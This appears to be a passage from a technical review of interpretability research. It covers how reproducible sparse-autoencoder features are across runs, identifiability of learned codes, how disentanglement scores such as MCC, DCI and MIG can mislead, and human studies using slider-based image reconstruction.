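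In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature pointing within about 46 degrees of the same direction, which is far closer than expected by chance in hundreds of dimensions. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

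The unstable features mattered less. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions only slightly, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their being active less often. These features tended to respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words.

Together, these features covered much the same set of directions in every run, so they weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had their own directions, and the other twenty were crowded into a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the eighty almost every time. The features they learned for the crowded plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because each run divided the plane differently. This is the old rotation problem, confined to part of the code. It may not explain every unstable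 feature in a real model.

In a control test, autoencoders were trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few features were stable, but automatically written explanations of the features could still score well. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network has learned.

Good reconstruction is also weak evidence, because autoencoders can reconstruct about equally well while learning different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million words or word pieces with versions trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, even the smallest amount of data gave nearly the same reconstruction quality. But under a strict test, which required both the encoder and decoder directions of a feature to match, one TopK-style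 autoencoder trained on that amount shared only 2.2% of its features with the full version. The share rose to 16.9% with 25 million and 28.9% with 50 million. For a ReLU autoencoder, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%.

Agreement was much higher under a looser test. For two-thirds of the TopK-style features at 5 million, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner in the full version, though the directions often differed substantially. Such partners can have unrelated meanings, as in one pair from the ReLU autoencoders that matched a feature for medical words with a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

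### Designing an autoencoder that gives the same answer twice

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello proved that even a perfectly stable set of directions, or *dictionary*, doesn't guarantee stable codes. Suppose a dictionary contains east (1, 0), north (0, 1) and north-east (0.71, 0.71), and a code may use up to two of them. The point (1, 1) is one unit of east plus one of north, but also 1.41 units of north-east. Two encoders could share this dictionary and reconstruct the point perfectly, yet represent it with different features.

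They proposed three changes to the standard TopK design:

- Features can be negative, so opposite directions no longer need separate features.
- A penalty discourages overlap between the directions of features that are likely to compete or occur together.
- The encoder improves its code over five steps instead of computing it in one.

The penalty aims at a condition from signal processing, which requires

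(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for a small δ. This means that a code and its reconstruction must have nearly the same length. The compass example fails badly: one unit of east plus one of north minus 1.41 of north-east has a squared length of 4 as a code, but its reconstruction is zero. Checking every combination of features would take far too long, so the researchers require the condition only for combinations that come from pairs of codes in the data. They prove that if it holds, the reconstruction error is low and the features occur in varied enough combinations, then separate runs give nearly the same dictionary and the same codes, apart from order and sign.

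The table shows the overlap between the features active in two runs. After matching the two dictionaries, the overlap is the number of features active in both codes divided by the number active in either.

| Design | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Negative features allowed | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
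| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The full design was almost perfectly stable on artificial data but less stable than plain TopK on both real networks. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training it, since it also had the lowest reconstruction error. But that error was 0.148 for Pythia and 0.001 for the artificial data, and the theorem guarantees close agreement only when the error is small. Real activations may also not be sums of a few fixed directions, whereas the artificial data were constructed that way.

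### Mixed meanings in the most influential features

Averages over thousands of features can hide problems in the few that matter most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined more than 600 sparse autoencoders and ranked the features of each by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activity in the code. One language model described what each feature responds to, and another used the description to rank three examples by how strongly they activated the feature. The second model got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing. The gap is small, and two of the seven types of autoencoder didn't show it. Ideally, though, the dominant features would score higher, because they affect any explanation most.

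Dominant features were also more redundant. A feature in the top quarter typically had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (features that add nearly the same direction) as the average active feature. In one autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "their" and "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only 7 times together. Adding either feature's direction to the activations raised the model's score for the same test word by a similar amount. Zhang and Wang call this pattern *feature sharding*. Each feature looks specific because it is active in its own context, but both have much the same effect on the output. Someone who traced an output to the first feature might wrongly conclude that the output depended on the word "the".

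### Agreement between runs and agreement with the true factors

Even perfect agreement between runs wouldn't show that the features are right, just as it wouldn't for the VAEs that Duan and colleagues compared. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) call a model *statistically identifiable* if repeated training gives the same code, up to simple changes such as reordering, and *structurally identifiable* if that code also matches the true factors. We can test for statistical identifiability by training twice, but testing for structural identifiability requires knowing the true factors.

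The same paper describes a simple way to get closer to both. It starts from decoders that nearly preserve distances, so that a small step in the code changes the output by about the same amount everywhere and in every direction. Suppose two such models produce the same outputs. Two images that are far apart in one model's code must then be about equally far apart in the other's. The codes can therefore differ only by roughly a rotation, a reflection or a shift. Independent component analysis can remove this kind of ambiguity, which leads to a three-step recipe:

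1. Train an ordinary autoencoder, using a standard penalty on large weights to keep the decoder from stretching distances too much.
2. Rescale its code so that the dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Rotate the code with independent component analysis.

Recovering the true factors also requires a generator that nearly preserves distances, and factors that are independent and don't follow bell curves. A white square sliding across a black background meets the distance condition, because each step to the right turns one column of pixels white and another black, wherever the square is. If the square can also grow, the condition holds only roughly, because a step changes more pixels when the square is larger. The distance condition is stricter than the perpendicular condition of Gresele and colleagues, which lets the factors' effects differ in size.

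The researchers tested the method on four image collections with known factors. In the table, a score of 1 means that each dimension encodes only one factor.

| Model | Average of four collections | Shapes3D | Robot-arm photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Autoencoder with the recipe | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

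The recipe more than doubled the plain autoencoder's score on Shapes3D but barely changed it on the only real photographs tested. The researchers used the known factors to choose each model's settings, so the scores show the methods' best-case performance.

The last two steps work on a network that someone else has trained. The researchers applied them to OpenPhenom, a large model of microscope images of cells. Its code mixes the effects of switching off a gene with differences between laboratory batches. They trained classifiers to tell altered cells from normal ones and tested them on unseen batches, using a measure that gives 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The average score over the six genes they report was 0.69 with the original code, 0.72 after rescaling and 0.73 after the final rotation. Replacing the final rotation with a random one gave 0.70, so the choice of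 directions mattered slightly.

### Right outputs from a tangled network

Reading out the factors assumes that the network has organised them well. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce a *fractured entangled representation*, which splits one concept into disconnected copies and entangles things that should be separate. A program with the same flaws would repeat one calculation in many files, with slight differences, and a change to one part would break others. The ideal is a *unified factored representation*, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent regularities apart.

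Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so the researchers could display what every neuron computes as an image. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose pictures they liked from a set of 15 and a program made altered versions of the networks that drew them. The researchers then gave a network with an equivalent layout random weights and trained it in the usual way to draw the same skull. It reproduced the picture almost perfectly.

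The two networks were organized very differently inside. In the evolved network, symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons handled features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two halves became symmetric only in the final layer, and changing any weight distorted the picture in ways that made no visual sense.

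The trained network is unlikely to hold the same factors in a simple rotated form, a possibility that superposition would suggest. When Kumar, Clune and colleagues changed the weights in other directions, including random changes to all of them at once, the trained network's skull still lost its shape, while the evolved network's skull changed in meaningful ways. The trained network could still hold the factors under a more complicated transformation.

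It is less clear whether the result applies to large models. The trained network was given only one skull, so it gained nothing by storing the two halves as one pattern. A network trained to draw millions of skulls might benefit greatly from using their symmetry. The researchers accept that more data could unify a representation, but leave testing this to future work. Picbreeder's visitors also favoured pictures that led to interesting variations, which may have selected for well-organised networks.

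They also give examples from language models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. This suggests that it had separate methods for adding different kinds of object. GPT-4 got both right, but it may have learned either a single method or separate methods that all work. We can't tell which from its answers, just as we couldn't tell the two networks apart by looking at the skulls.

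The same uncertainty affects feature splitting. If an autoencoder uses ten features for past tense, it may have split one concept into ten, or the network may represent past tense in ten places. The success of Mueller and colleagues' probes doesn't show which is true, because a probe can add up ten separate signals as easily as it can read one. *Transformers learn factored representations* is evidence for the first possibility, but it used sequences designed to have separate parts.

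If the network itself is fractured, a better autoencoder would only describe the fractures more accurately, so any fix would have to happen during training. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up from November, proposes an extra training penalty, computed by an autoencoder, to encourage regular representations like those of the Picbreeder networks.

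## Whether scores can show that factors have been separated

Researchers usually judge whether a code is disentangled by computing codes for images with known factors and scoring how well the two match, typically from 0 to 1. This lets them compare thousands of models, but a code can score high without separating the factors. Most of the language-model features that Mueller and colleagues tested, for example, scored well but still changed several concepts when used to steer the model.

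"Disentangled" covers several properties, which is part of the difficulty. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, call a code *modular* if each dimension follows only one factor, *compact* if each factor affects only one dimension, and *explicit* if we can work out the factors from the code. The sine and cosine of an angle are modular and explicit but not compact, because they use two dimensions for one factor. A single number that identifies which of 1,024 positions a shape occupies in dSprites is compact and explicit, but it isn't modular, since it depends on both column and row.

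### Guessing the fixed factor

The score that Higgins and colleagues introduced with the β-VAE tests whether a classifier can tell which factor the tester held fixed. In the version that Locatello and colleagues used, it works like this:

1. Choose a factor at random, such as the column, and a value for it. Draw two batches of 64 images that all share this value and vary in every other factor.
2. Pair each image in one batch with an image in the other. Take the absolute difference between their codes in each dimension, and add up the differences over all pairs.
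3. Repeat this many times, then train a linear classifier to name the fixed factor from these sums. Its accuracy is the score.

In a disentangled code, the dimension for the column shows no difference when the column is fixed, so the classifier can easily identify the column as the fixed factor. But it can also succeed when the code leaves out a factor. Suppose the factors are column, row and size, and the code records only column and row. If both dimensions show differences, neither the column nor the row is fixed, so the fixed factor must be size. The classifier therefore scores 100%, which is how the β-VAE that Kim and Mnih examined could get a perfect score without encoding rotation.

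Kim and Mnih's own score, usually called the FactorVAE score, prevents this. The tester fixes one factor in a batch of images and finds the dimension that varies least, relative to its variance over the whole collection. After many batches, the tester assigns each dimension to the factor that was most often fixed when that dimension varied least. The score is the share of batches in which this assignment gives the right factor. In the example, fixing the size leaves the other two dimensions equally variable, so either may come out lowest by chance. Both are already assigned to other factors, so the assignment never gives size, and the score is about 67%.

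Both scores can still be perfect for an entangled code. Let a and b be the column and row of a shape, each rescaled to have variance 1, and take the code (2a + b, a + 2b). When a is fixed, any change in b moves the second number twice as far as the first, and the reverse is true when b is fixed. A linear classifier can therefore always identify the fixed factor, and so can the least variable dimension. Both scores are 100%, although each dimension mixes column and row.

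*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) gives a similar example with three factors. Each dimension is a weighted sum of all three, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6, yet the FactorVAE score is 1. When the first factor is fixed, the first dimension keeps about 62% of its variance and the other two keep about 76%, which is enough of a difference to identify the factor in a large batch.

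### The mutual information gap

Chen and colleagues measured how much information each dimension carries about each factor. For a factor v, their *mutual information gap*, or MIG, is

[I(v; best dimension) − I(v; second-best dimension)] / H(v)

where H(v) is the entropy of the factor. The overall score is the average over all factors. Suppose a factor has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. If the best dimension carries 1.5 bits about it and the next carries 0.5, the gap is (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5.

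Chen and colleagues subtract the second-best dimension because a code that mixes its factors, or stores one of them twice, has several dimensions that are informative about the same factor. If a and b follow independent bell curves, the two dimensions of the code (2a + b, a + 2b) carry about 1.16 and 0.16 bits about a, a difference of 1 bit. The gap is this difference divided by the entropy of a, so it is 0.2 if we record a finely enough to give it 5 bits of entropy and 0.1 if we record it with 10 bits, although the code is the same. A perfect code would score 1 in both cases.

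The gap measures compactness. The single number that identifies each of the 1,024 positions carries all 5 bits about the column and all 5 about the row. If the other dimensions carry no information, both gaps are 1, even though this number combines the two factors. The sine and cosine of an angle are equally informative about it, so they scored 0 when Carbonneau and colleagues tested them. Codes with two or four exact copies of each factor also scored 0.

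### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

In 2018 Eastwood and Williams proposed measuring the three properties separately. Their framework, DCI, measures *disentanglement*, *completeness* and *informativeness*, which correspond to modularity, compactness and explicitness. The tester trains a probe to predict each factor from the whole code and records how important each dimension was to each prediction. In a linear probe, the importance can be the size of the dimension's weight.

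To score one dimension, we divide its importances by their sum, which gives a share pₖ for each of the K factors. The disentanglement of the dimension is

D = 1 + Σ pₖ log_K pₖ

D is 1 if one factor has all the importance and 0 if all factors are equally important. For two factors with importances 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is −0.137 − 0.332 = −0.469, so D is about 0.53. The overall disentanglement score weights each dimension by its share of the total importance. Completeness applies the same kind of formula to each factor, using its importances across the dimensions. Informativeness measures how accurately the probes predict the factors.

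The disentanglement score can fall considerably when dimensions have even a little importance for other factors. Sepliarskaia and colleagues imagined a code for 11 factors in which every dimension has a share of 0.8 for its own factor and 0.02 for each of the other ten. It scores only 0.6. But dimensions with little total importance hardly affect the score. If one dimension has importances of 1 and 0 for two factors and another has 0.01 and 0.09, the second dimension scores 0.53 by itself, but the overall score is 0.957, even though the code holds little information about the second factor.

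The result also depends on the probe. Carbonneau and colleagues gave random numbers to a lasso probe, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero. The disentanglement score was above 0.3 because the few remaining weights made some dimensions appear to follow a single factor. Many researchers now use decision trees instead. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026), for instance, trains them on 10,000 images and reports the disentanglement score alongside the FactorVAE score and the mutual information gap.

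### Mean correlation and explained variance

Research on identifiability relies more on two other scores, the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) and R². *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA, and found that 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (September 2026) still uses MCC to test whether a model recovers individual factors and R² to test whether it recovers them as a block.

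MCC pairs each factor with a different dimension of the code:

MCC = (1/d) max Σ |corr(factor i, its partner)|

Here d is the number of factors, and the maximum is over all possible pairings. For the code (2a + b, a + 2b), the best pairing matches a with the first number and b with the second. If a and b are uncorrelated and have equal variance, both correlations are 2/√5, so the MCC is 0.89. This is less impressive than it looks, because even the sum and difference of a and b have an MCC of 0.71. No rotation of these two factors can score lower.

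R² is the share of the variance in the factors that a predictor can explain from the code. It measures whether the code contains information about the factors, regardless of how that information is arranged. In the example, twice the first number minus the second is 3a, so a linear predictor can recover a exactly. It can recover b in the same way, so R² is 1.

The predictor's weights for a are 2/3 and −1/3, and its weights for b are −1/3 and 2/3. Each dimension therefore has importance shares of 0.67 and 0.33, so the DCI disentanglement is 0.08. A perfectly disentangled code would score 1 on every line of this table.

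| Score | Value for the code (2a + b, a + 2b) |
|---|---|
| β-VAE score | 1.00 |
| FactorVAE score | 1.00 |
| R² | 1.00 |
| MCC | 0.89 |
| Mutual information gap, for 5-bit factors | 0.20 |
| DCI disentanglement, linear probe | 0.08 |

Someone who reported only one of these scores could describe the same code as perfect or as almost completely entangled.

### Reviews before 2026

Sepliarskaia and colleagues checked whether each of five scores is high for every good code and low for every bad one. Only the mutual information gap met both conditions. They judged it by compactness, so the number that lists all 1,024 positions doesn't count against that score.

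Carbonneau and colleagues then showed that the choice of score affects which model a user would pick. On each of two collections, Cars3D and SmallNORB, they trained 36 β-VAEs, one for each combination of six penalty strengths and six code sizes. The models' rankings under different scores often agreed only weakly, and some were negatively correlated. This fits the study of 12,000 models, in which the scores agreed better on dSprites than on more realistic images.

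To find out why, Carbonneau and colleagues replaced the trained models with formulas that turned factors directly into codes. In one test with eight factors, each code dimension mixed two neighbouring factors equally, yet the β-VAE score was still perfect. They concluded that DCI with random forests, which average many decision trees, was the best all-round choice, although it was slow and needed careful tuning.

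*Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) used the same approach and found errors in both directions. The β-VAE score for a rotated code was 0.96. The FactorVAE score for that code was only 0.34, but a modular code with redundant dimensions also scored low, at 0.33, the same as random numbers.

### Stress tests with codes built by hand

Joshi and colleagues extended these tests in February 2026 to the scores that identifiability research uses. They drew factors at random and computed the codes from formulas, usually with 1,000 samples and five factors, and repeated each test five times. Because they trained no encoders, a misleading result had to come from the score. They propose that a score should have four properties:

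- For a given encoder, it doesn't change when the true factors become more or less correlated.
- It is perfect if the code keeps every factor that can vary independently, and lower if the code loses one.
- It doesn't change when a code gains dimensions but recovers the factors equally well.
- It is close to zero for random numbers.

None of the scores has all four properties. The table lists the verdicts on these scores, including one on T-MEX, a 2025 score for factors that influence one another.

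| Score | Unaffected by correlation | Detects lost factors correctly | Unaffected by extra dimensions | Near zero for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | no | no | no | no |
| R² | yes | partly | no | yes |
| DCI disentanglement | partly | partly | no | partly |
| Mutual information gap | no | no | no | partly |
| T-MEX | partly | no | no | partly |

### When the factors are correlated

The code (2a + b, a + 2b) shows how correlation misleads MCC. If a and b have correlation ρ, the covariance between a and 2a + b is 2 + ρ, and the variance of 2a + b is 5 + 4ρ. By symmetry, the same holds for b and the second number, so

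MCC = (2 + ρ)/√(5 + 4ρ)

The score is 0.89 when ρ is 0 and 2.9/√8.6, or 0.99, when ρ is 0.9. The encoder mixes the factors in the same way in both cases, but at ρ = 0.9, b is so similar to a that adding some of b to a changes little. A perfectly disentangled code scores 1 in both cases, so the gap between the two codes shrinks from 0.11 to 0.01. A negative correlation can lower the score slightly, to 0.87 at ρ = −0.5, but the score approaches 1 as ρ nears −1.

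Joshi and colleagues proved this pattern for mixtures of this kind and found entangled codes with an MCC as high as 0.97. DCI disentanglement, by contrast, fell close to zero after almost any mixing, so a code that holds all the information is hard to distinguish from one that holds none. For a perfect code with at least five factors, the mutual information gap fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99.

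R² stays at 1 for any reversible linear mixture, however correlated the factors are. But it can mislead when a tester uses it to check what a single part of the code contains. If one dimension records only a, and a and b have a correlation of 0.9, that dimension still explains 81% of the variance in b, so it may appear to have recovered both.

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, tested this with three factors, some of which influenced others. They trained a code to represent only the first. It predicted that factor with an R² of 0.998, but also the second and third with 0.75 and 0.80. They then mixed the second and third factors into the code. The R² for those two factors fell to 0.54 and 0.66, although the code now depended on them directly.

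Their alternative, T-MEX, tests whether the code still depends on a factor once we know all the other factors, then counts how many results differ from what the theory predicts, so a perfect score is zero. The average was 0.12 errors for the clean code and 2.00 for the contaminated one. Yao and colleagues also applied T-MEX to 2,400 models of ant behaviour in videos from a real experiment. Among models with at least 80% accuracy, those with no errors gave less biased estimates of how exposure to a pathogen affected grooming.

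### When factors are missing

For the second property, Joshi and colleagues started with ten independent factors and removed them from the code one by one, leaving the others intact. When only one factor remained, R² had fallen to about 0.1, as it should, but MCC was still 1. The MCC result partly reflects their convention of averaging only over factors that have a partner. Dividing by all ten would have given 0.1.

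They also prove that, with unlimited data, DCI disentanglement is still perfect after the code has lost nine of ten factors. The surviving dimension helps to predict only its own factor, so it scores 1. No dimension helps to predict the other nine factors, so they have zero importance and drop out of the weighted average. In the experiment, which used 1,000 samples, the score declined steadily as factors disappeared, perhaps because the probes for the missing factors fitted chance patterns. DCI informativeness would show the loss in either case, but only if the researcher reports it.

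A code can sometimes leave out a factor without losing information. If one factor is the cube of another, a code needs only one of them, and R² and DCI disentanglement both stayed near 1 when Joshi and colleagues removed the redundant one. But when a factor depended on two others together, as voltage depends on current and resistance, none of the scores showed that the shorter code was still complete.

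### When the code has extra dimensions

Researchers normally use long codes when they don't know how many factors there are, and sparse autoencoders may have thousands of dimensions. Joshi and colleagues found that extra dimensions can lower a good code's score. When they replaced each factor with its sine and cosine, the MCC was about 0.85, because neither number alone follows the factor exactly. When they spread each factor over ten dimensions, the MCC fell to about 0.65, although a decoder could still recover every factor. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1, because each dimension still depended on only one factor.

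Extra dimensions can also make a bad code score better. When every dimension was a linear mixture of the factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 for a code with 1.5 times as many dimensions as factors to about 0.80 for one with ten times as many. R² was stable in most of these tests but fell sharply for one nonlinear code, in which the extra dimensions combined several factors.

For long codes, *CausalVerse* (2025) keeps only the dimensions that best match the true factors and computes MCC on those. This removes unused dimensions, but the score is still too low for a code that spreads one factor over several dimensions. A longer code is also more likely to contain dimensions that match the factors by chance.

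### When the code is pure noise

In a small sample, unrelated numbers are rarely exactly uncorrelated. With n samples, their correlation is typically around 1/√n, or 0.22 for 20 samples. MCC looks for the best partner among m dimensions, which raises the expected result to roughly

√(2 ln m / n)

Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when the code had as many dimensions as there were factors and half as many as there were samples. Their formula, which they say underestimates the effect in small samples, gives only 0.48 for that case. DCI disentanglement rose moderately in such conditions, while R² stayed near zero because they measured it on samples the predictor had not seen.

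They advise against trusting MCC when the code has more than a tenth as many dimensions as there are samples. This rule is too simple, because the formula doesn't depend only on that ratio. It gives an MCC for noise of 0.48 with 10 dimensions and 20 samples, but 0.08 with 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 samples. With 4,096 language model activations and 400 samples, it gives about 0.2, even though there are ten times as many dimensions as samples. An MCC of 0.83 for noise therefore probably results from a very small sample, and the risk in a larger study may be much lower.

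### Using the scores together

It is safest to measure the noise level directly. Joshi and colleagues recommend scoring a random code with the same numbers of dimensions, factors and samples as the real one, and reporting both results. A deliberately mixed code is a useful second baseline. If the true factors a and b have a correlation of 0.9 and the code (2a + b, a + 2b) gets an MCC of 0.99, the same score from a trained model does not show that it has separated the factors.

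When the factors are independent and the code has one dimension per factor, Joshi and colleagues consider MCC, R² and DCI disentanglement all reliable. For correlated factors they prefer R², and for codes with extra dimensions they advise using several scores and comparing the code with one that has no extra dimensions. But R² is equally high for separated and mixed factors, so reporting it alongside a separation score is more useful than using it instead of one. A high R² with a low DCI disentanglement suggests that the information is present but mixed, while a low R² means that the predictor could not recover all of the information.

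Carbonneau and colleagues add that testers should report a separate score for each factor, because an average can hide a factor the model missed completely. They also recommend repeating the measurement, since many scores depend on random batches or on how the tester trains a probe.

All these recommendations come from tests on codes that researchers built by hand. Joshi and colleagues didn't test discrete factors or encoders that add noise, such as a VAE's, and they leave a systematic study of trained encoders to future work. The tests show that the scores can fail, but not how often published results are wrong.

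### The need for true factors

All of these scores require the true factors. Ordinary photographs don't supply them, and even listing them is hard. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that lighting alone includes a lamp's position, direction, colour, shape, size and intensity. They tested perfect codes for eight factors while treating only some of the factors as known. Most scores stayed high, but a few fell because they counted the dimensions that encoded the other factors as errors.

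The choice of which list of factors to use also affects the result. Sepliarskaia and colleagues note that we can describe a set of rectangles by length and width, or by width and diagonal. A code that separates length from width is perfect by the first list but not by the second, and we can't tell from the score which list is better.

When the true factors are unknown, researchers have to use indirect evidence. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) recommends choosing the model that gives unseen data the highest probability. With data from interventions, this method can expose a wrong assumption about which factors influence which. But it can't distinguish between the separated and mixed codes of the impossibility theorem, because they fit single images equally well.

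Another option is to compute the MCC between two training runs, as *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes. But as with the VAEs that Duan and colleagues compared, agreement doesn't show that the factors are right. If the true factors are a and b, two runs that both learn the code (2a + b, a + 2b) have an MCC of 1, even though each coordinate mixes the two factors.

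## Whether people can understand the factors a model finds

A dimension of a code can follow one true factor exactly and still make no sense to a person, partly because the model doesn't label it. If a model turns a face into ten numbers, nothing about the seventh number shows whether it represents lighting or age. Someone has to compare images with high and low values of that number, or look at a latent traversal, and guess what is changing.

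A dimension may also combine things that people think of separately. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021), people controlled a VAE trained on the dSprites shapes. One participant found that two of the controls moved the shape diagonally, much as they would if the model stored the sum and difference of its horizontal and vertical coordinates. The participant could tell that both controls affected position, but had to experiment to get the shape to the right place.

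Even well-separated factors are confusing when the effect of one depends on another. Ross and colleagues also made a collection of curves, each the sum of a straight line and a wave. The five factors are the slope and height of the line and the amplitude, frequency and phase of the wave. If the amplitude is close to zero, changing the frequency has almost no visible effect, so someone who tried the frequency control on such a curve might conclude that it did nothing. Better disentangling wouldn't help, because these are already the true factors.

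### Four quantities with two degrees of freedom

People may also expect one list of factors when the model has found a different list that is just as good. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a current flowing through a resistor. Sensors record the surrounding temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. Two physical laws connect these quantities:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)), V = IR

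R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α is the rate at which resistance rises with temperature. The two laws leave the four quantities with two degrees of freedom, so two well-chosen numbers determine all four.

Suppose the resistance is 100 ohms at 20 °C and rises by 0.4 ohms per degree. At 45 °C it is 110 ohms, and a current of 0.1 amperes requires 11 volts. A code that stores temperature and current is complete, because resistance and voltage follow from them. Any other pair of these four quantities also works, except temperature and resistance. That pair fails because the temperature already determines the resistance.

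The effect of changing one dimension depends on which other variable the code stores. If we raise the voltage from 11 to 12 volts in the code that stores temperature and voltage, the temperature stays at 45 °C and the current rises to about 0.109 amperes. If we do the same in the code that stores current and voltage, the current stays at 0.1 amperes, so the resistance must be 120 ohms and the temperature 70 °C. "Voltage" is the correct name for the dimension in both codes, but a user can't predict from the name alone what else will change when the voltage goes up.

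The sensor readings can't show which list is right, because all five pairs describe the same readings. An extra assumption, such as that the factors are statistically independent, could favour one of them. Temperature and current will be independent if a laboratory sets them separately. But that independence reflects how the laboratory ran the experiment, not necessarily what a user needs. Someone worried about overheating needs the temperature, while someone choosing a battery needs the voltage. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and can't be determined from the representation.

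### Rebuilding an image with sliders

Since there may be no single correct list of factors, Ross and colleagues measured how well people understood a code by asking them to use it to match an image. Each question showed a starting image and a target image, both produced by the same model, with one slider for each continuous dimension of the code. Moving a slider changed the starting image immediately. Participants tried to make the two images agree on 90% of their active pixels, and could skip a question after 30 seconds. The test doesn't require knowing the true factors, so it also works on real data.

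The researchers compared three models with five dimensions each: a plain autoencoder, a VAE, and a model whose sliders controlled the true factors. For each collection, 15 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job market, answered five questions about each model. The table shows how many questions they completed and each model's DCI disentanglement score.

| Model | Shapes completed | DCI, shapes | Curves completed | DCI, curves |
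|---|---|---|---|---|
| True factors | 75% | 1.00 | 83% | 1.00 |
| VAE | 51% | 0.40 | 63% | 0.40 |
| Plain autoencoder | 15% | 0.14 | 34% | 0.21 |

The gap between the true factors and the plain autoencoder is large and statistically clear on both collections, though the VAE's position between them is less certain. Completion rates follow the same order as the disentanglement scores, but difficulty ratings did not always match the scores. The VAE scored 0.40 on both collections, yet participants rated its difficulty above 6 out of 7 on the shapes and only about 4 on the curves. Ross and colleagues suspect that the diagonal controls made the shapes harder. On the curves, the VAE had separate controls for slope and height.

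Completing a question doesn't prove that someone understood the model. When the sliders made no sense, people moved them one at a time and watched whether the agreement figure went up. This was slow but undemanding, and one participant said you could hold a conversation while doing it. People also failed a quarter of the shape questions even with the true factors, so failing a question doesn't prove that someone was confused.

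### Why guessing one dimension failed

Another 60 people did a more conventional test. They saw an image and guessed whether one hidden dimension had a low, medium or high value. To help them, some were shown latent traversals, and others were shown example images sorted into low, medium and high groups. Random guesses would be right a third of the time.

This test did not reliably distinguish the models. With sorted examples of shapes, people were right 75% of the time for the true factors and 61% for the plain autoencoder. With curves, they were right 65% of the time for the true factors and 81% for the autoencoder. None of these differences was significant at the strict threshold the researchers set to account for their 435 statistical tests.

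Interviews with three students who tried the tests beforehand help explain the result. The students matched the image to the examples by eye, without working out what the dimension meant. This was easy for the autoencoder's curves, because the examples in the high group looked much alike, as did those in the low group. It was harder for the true factors. For example, a rotation close to zero counts as low and one close to a full turn counts as high, but the two pictures are almost identical.

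People also struggled to notice a shape moving sideways, because the traversals themselves ran from left to right, but they almost always recognised vertical movement. Latent traversals in research papers have the same layout, so readers may have the same difficulty.

### Handwritten digits

Ross and colleagues then used the slider test on handwritten digits, which have no known list of factors apart from the digit itself. They tested seven models with 15 people each, 105 in all. Each person answered seven questions and had to reach 75% agreement.

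| Model | Completed, 5 dimensions | Completed, 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 38% | 35% |
| VAE | 40% | not tested |
| InfoGAN | 51% | not tested |
| β-TCVAE | 62% | not tested |
| β-TCVAE trained with digit labels | 73% | 71% |

The researchers needed 156 participants to get these 105, because they excluded anyone who rebuilt no digits. For the ten-dimensional autoencoder, they kept only 42% of participants. The exclusions probably made the hardest models look better than they were, although some of those excluded had failed because they overlooked the buttons for choosing a digit.

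Ten students also tried three of the models while thinking aloud. All ten found the model with digit labels easier to understand than the plain autoencoder, largely because they could choose the digit directly. They gave similar names to some of its other dimensions, such as "rotate", "Rotation" and "LR Skew" for the same slider. For the β-TCVAE without labels, they wrote names like "6-7", which suggests the slider turned one digit into another. One student felt they understood some dimensions but had trouble describing them because "there's not an agreed upon word for it".

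A model that can draw fewer different images might be easier to use because users have fewer ways to go wrong. The β-TCVAE without labels reproduced digits least accurately, so a limited range may have made it easier to use. But the version with labels was more accurate and people still did better with it, so a smaller range of images can't explain the whole pattern.

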